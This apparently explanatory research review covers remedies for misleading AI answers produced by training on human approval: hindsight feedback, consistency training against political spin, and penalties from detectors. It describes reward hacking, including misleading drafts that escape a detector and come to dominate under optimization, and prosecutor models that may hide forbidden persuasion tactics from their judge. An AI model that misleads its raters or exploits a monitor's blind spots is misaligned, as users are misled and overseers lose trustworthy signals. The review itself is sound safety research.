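Hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues tested on shopping chatbots, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen how a simulated purchase turned out. The outcome depends on the product and not on how the chatbot described it, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them.

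Training on hindsight feedback is the remedy with the best evidence from human participants. Liang and colleagues had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the chatbot before and after those who bought a product learned whether it met their needs.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
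|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A product without the required feature counted as a benefit of −1, buying nothing as 0, and a suitable product as up to 1, depending on its price. On average, then, people who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing, but their immediate ratings did not reflect this. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update would have shown the two chatbots to be about equally popular.

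The benefit measure also captures some spin, because it falls by the same amount whether the chatbot lies about a television's resolution or omits it, provided the customer buys the wrong set. In separate simulations, training on immediate feedback made customers progressively worse off, while training on hindsight feedback made them steadily better off.

Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model scored 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback. Sycophancy hardly changed: the hindsight model scored 66.7 percent (lower is better), the original 68.5 and the immediate-feedback model 70.0. Shopping conversations may offer few occasions to contradict a user's opinion.

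Hindsight feedback works only if someone eventually learns the outcome. A shopper finds out when the television arrives, but a voter may never learn that a claim about a tax was misleading. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been rated badly for it. Buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, but not whether the chatbot had steered them away from a cheaper one.

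### Choosing better raters or writing rules

Giving raters access to sources should help in much the same way as hindsight, because it makes them more likely to know the truth. In the earlier calculation, misleading drafts lost their advantage once raters knew the truth more than half the time. The shopping study supports this indirectly, because learning a television's real resolution after buying it is much like reading the specifications beforehand. Sources would help less with spin, because every statement in it may be true.

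Having strangers rate the responses, rather than the users who wrote the requests, should reduce raters' bias toward responses that agree with them, which Shapira and colleagues suspect but did not test for. But a stranger may know no more about the subject than the user does.

Developers can also replace the rater with written rules that a model applies. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such rules against political spin in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They consider a model manipulative if it handles matching subjects on the left and right differently. Their rules describe 38 techniques, including heavier hedging on one side's claims, wording that hides who was responsible, and loaded labels such as "death tax". In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called "a blanket attack" on Islam. A reader who saw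 only one answer might find nothing wrong with it.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and 1,000 pairs of requests. Sentiment consistency measures how similar the two answers in a pair are in rhetoric and framing. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly and fully the model answers requests about both sides. A model that hedges every answer can score well on sentiment consistency but not on helpfulness consistency.

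The training doesn't compare mirrored answers directly. Half of its 1,000 prompts ask how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewards a direct answer whichever side it concerns. The other half ask the model to describe a controversial topic. For each topic, Gemini has already written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer on a five-point scale between them, and the reward is:

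reward = balance points × helpfulness points

An answer at the midpoint earns 4 points for balance, an answer one step to either side earns 2, and an answer at either end earns 1. A helpful answer earns 3 points for helpfulness, a fence-sitting one earns 1, and a broken one earns none. Multiplying the two scores gives a helpful, balanced answer 12 points, a helpful answer with a slight slant 6, and a balanced but evasive answer 4. Because the same standard applies to every topic, the answers to mirrored requests should become more alike.

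| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Telling Claude to be even-handed made its rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful by about the same amount. Training improved both consistency and helpfulness. On a public test of even-handedness written by other researchers, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82 to 98 percent, and its refusal rate fell from 4 percent to zero. So training didn't make the model less helpful on political requests, but these scores don't measure whether it became worse at mathematics or programming.

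Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. The sentiment score depends on how much two answers differ, so two equally slanted answers could score well. The balance points depend on where an answer falls between a slanted left-wing answer and a slanted right-wing one, even though the rules list false balance as a form of manipulation. The midpoint is the wrong target when one side has its facts wrong. A developer would also need to check facts.

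Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy, with one example answer that flatters the user and another that contradicts them, but they did not train such a model. The adapted method would have the same difficulty, because the right answer to a user who is plainly wrong isn't halfway between agreeing and disagreeing.

### Which tests each remedy has faced

| Remedy | Continued optimization | New subjects | Other audiences | Spin |
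|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and clean demonstrations | Mostly wore off within 100 steps | Same pattern in two other settings | Same pattern with a second simulated juror | Framing allowed |
| Penalty on forbidden strategies | Held for 200 steps, with the penalty in force | Held in two other settings | Held with a second simulated juror | Distortion fell less than coercion; framing allowed |
| Probe penalty | Best-of-32 selection only | Effect on responses measured only for poems | Two reward models | Tone of feedback only |
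| Reward for accurate beliefs | Little pressure to persuade | House selling only | One type of simulated listener | Covered by the measure |
| Hindsight feedback | Customers' benefit rose throughout training | Fewer hallucinations, about as much sycophancy | Worked with 200 people | Covered when it changes a purchase |
| Consistency training | No later training on approval | Held on other political tests | Four model judges | Main target, but facts unchecked |

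The results in the first column are weaker than they look because, apart from the demonstrations, every remedy was still in force when the researchers measured its effect. A company might train a model to be honest and later train it again on users' ratings. The prosecutors went through a similar sequence, first imitating clean demonstrations and then training on the juror's belief, and most of the benefit from the demonstrations disappeared.

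### When training finds the detector's blind spots

Any penalty depends on a detector, and training favors whatever the detector misses. Suppose again that 20 percent of drafts mislead and that they score one point higher than sound ones. A detector catches nine out of ten misleading drafts and subtracts three points from each one it catches.

| Share of drafts | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
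| Misleading, without the penalty | 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| Misleading, with the penalty | 20% | 9% | 16% | 79% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The penalty works at first, but under stronger optimization, misleading drafts that the detector misses come to make up most of the output, and the detector flags almost nothing. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies to the drafts the detector misses, but a better detector would. If the detector caught 99 percent of misleading drafts, 27 percent of drafts would mislead at β = 5, instead of 79 percent.

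Changing the signal avoids this problem to the extent that it removes the misleading drafts' scoring advantage, because the ones that escape then earn no extra reward. But new signals have blind spots too. Phan and colleagues found that rewarding balance alone pushed the model toward hedging and refusals, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushed it toward adopting the request's slant. They combined the rewards to prevent both.

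Their results also give the clearest evidence that training can improve a model rather than just teach it to exploit its judge's weaknesses. After training with Gemini as the judge, the model's sentiment consistency rose by 39 points when scored by Gemini, 41 by GPT-5.5, 37 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 by DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model had mainly learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses, the gain should have been clearly largest under Gemini. All four judges could still share the same errors, and no human readers checked whether the answers had become less misleading.

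The evidence on the prosecutors is weaker. In the main experiments, one model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the result, so any fabrication it missed would have raised both the reward and the final score. Human reviewers checked a set of games that included some by penalized prosecutors, and they agreed with 91 percent of the judge's verdicts on the six most common forbidden strategies. If the prosecutors had learned to hide those strategies from the judge, the reviewers should have found many that it had missed. But the judge's verdicts may have influenced the reviewers, and the penalized games came from halfway through training.

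Developers can guard against this by keeping a second detector out of training and having people read a sample of responses without seeing either detector's verdicts. The second detector will gradually lose its value if developers also use it to decide which version to release. Choosing the best of 20 versions by its score is best-of-N selection, and the chosen version may be the one whose faults the detector is most likely to miss.
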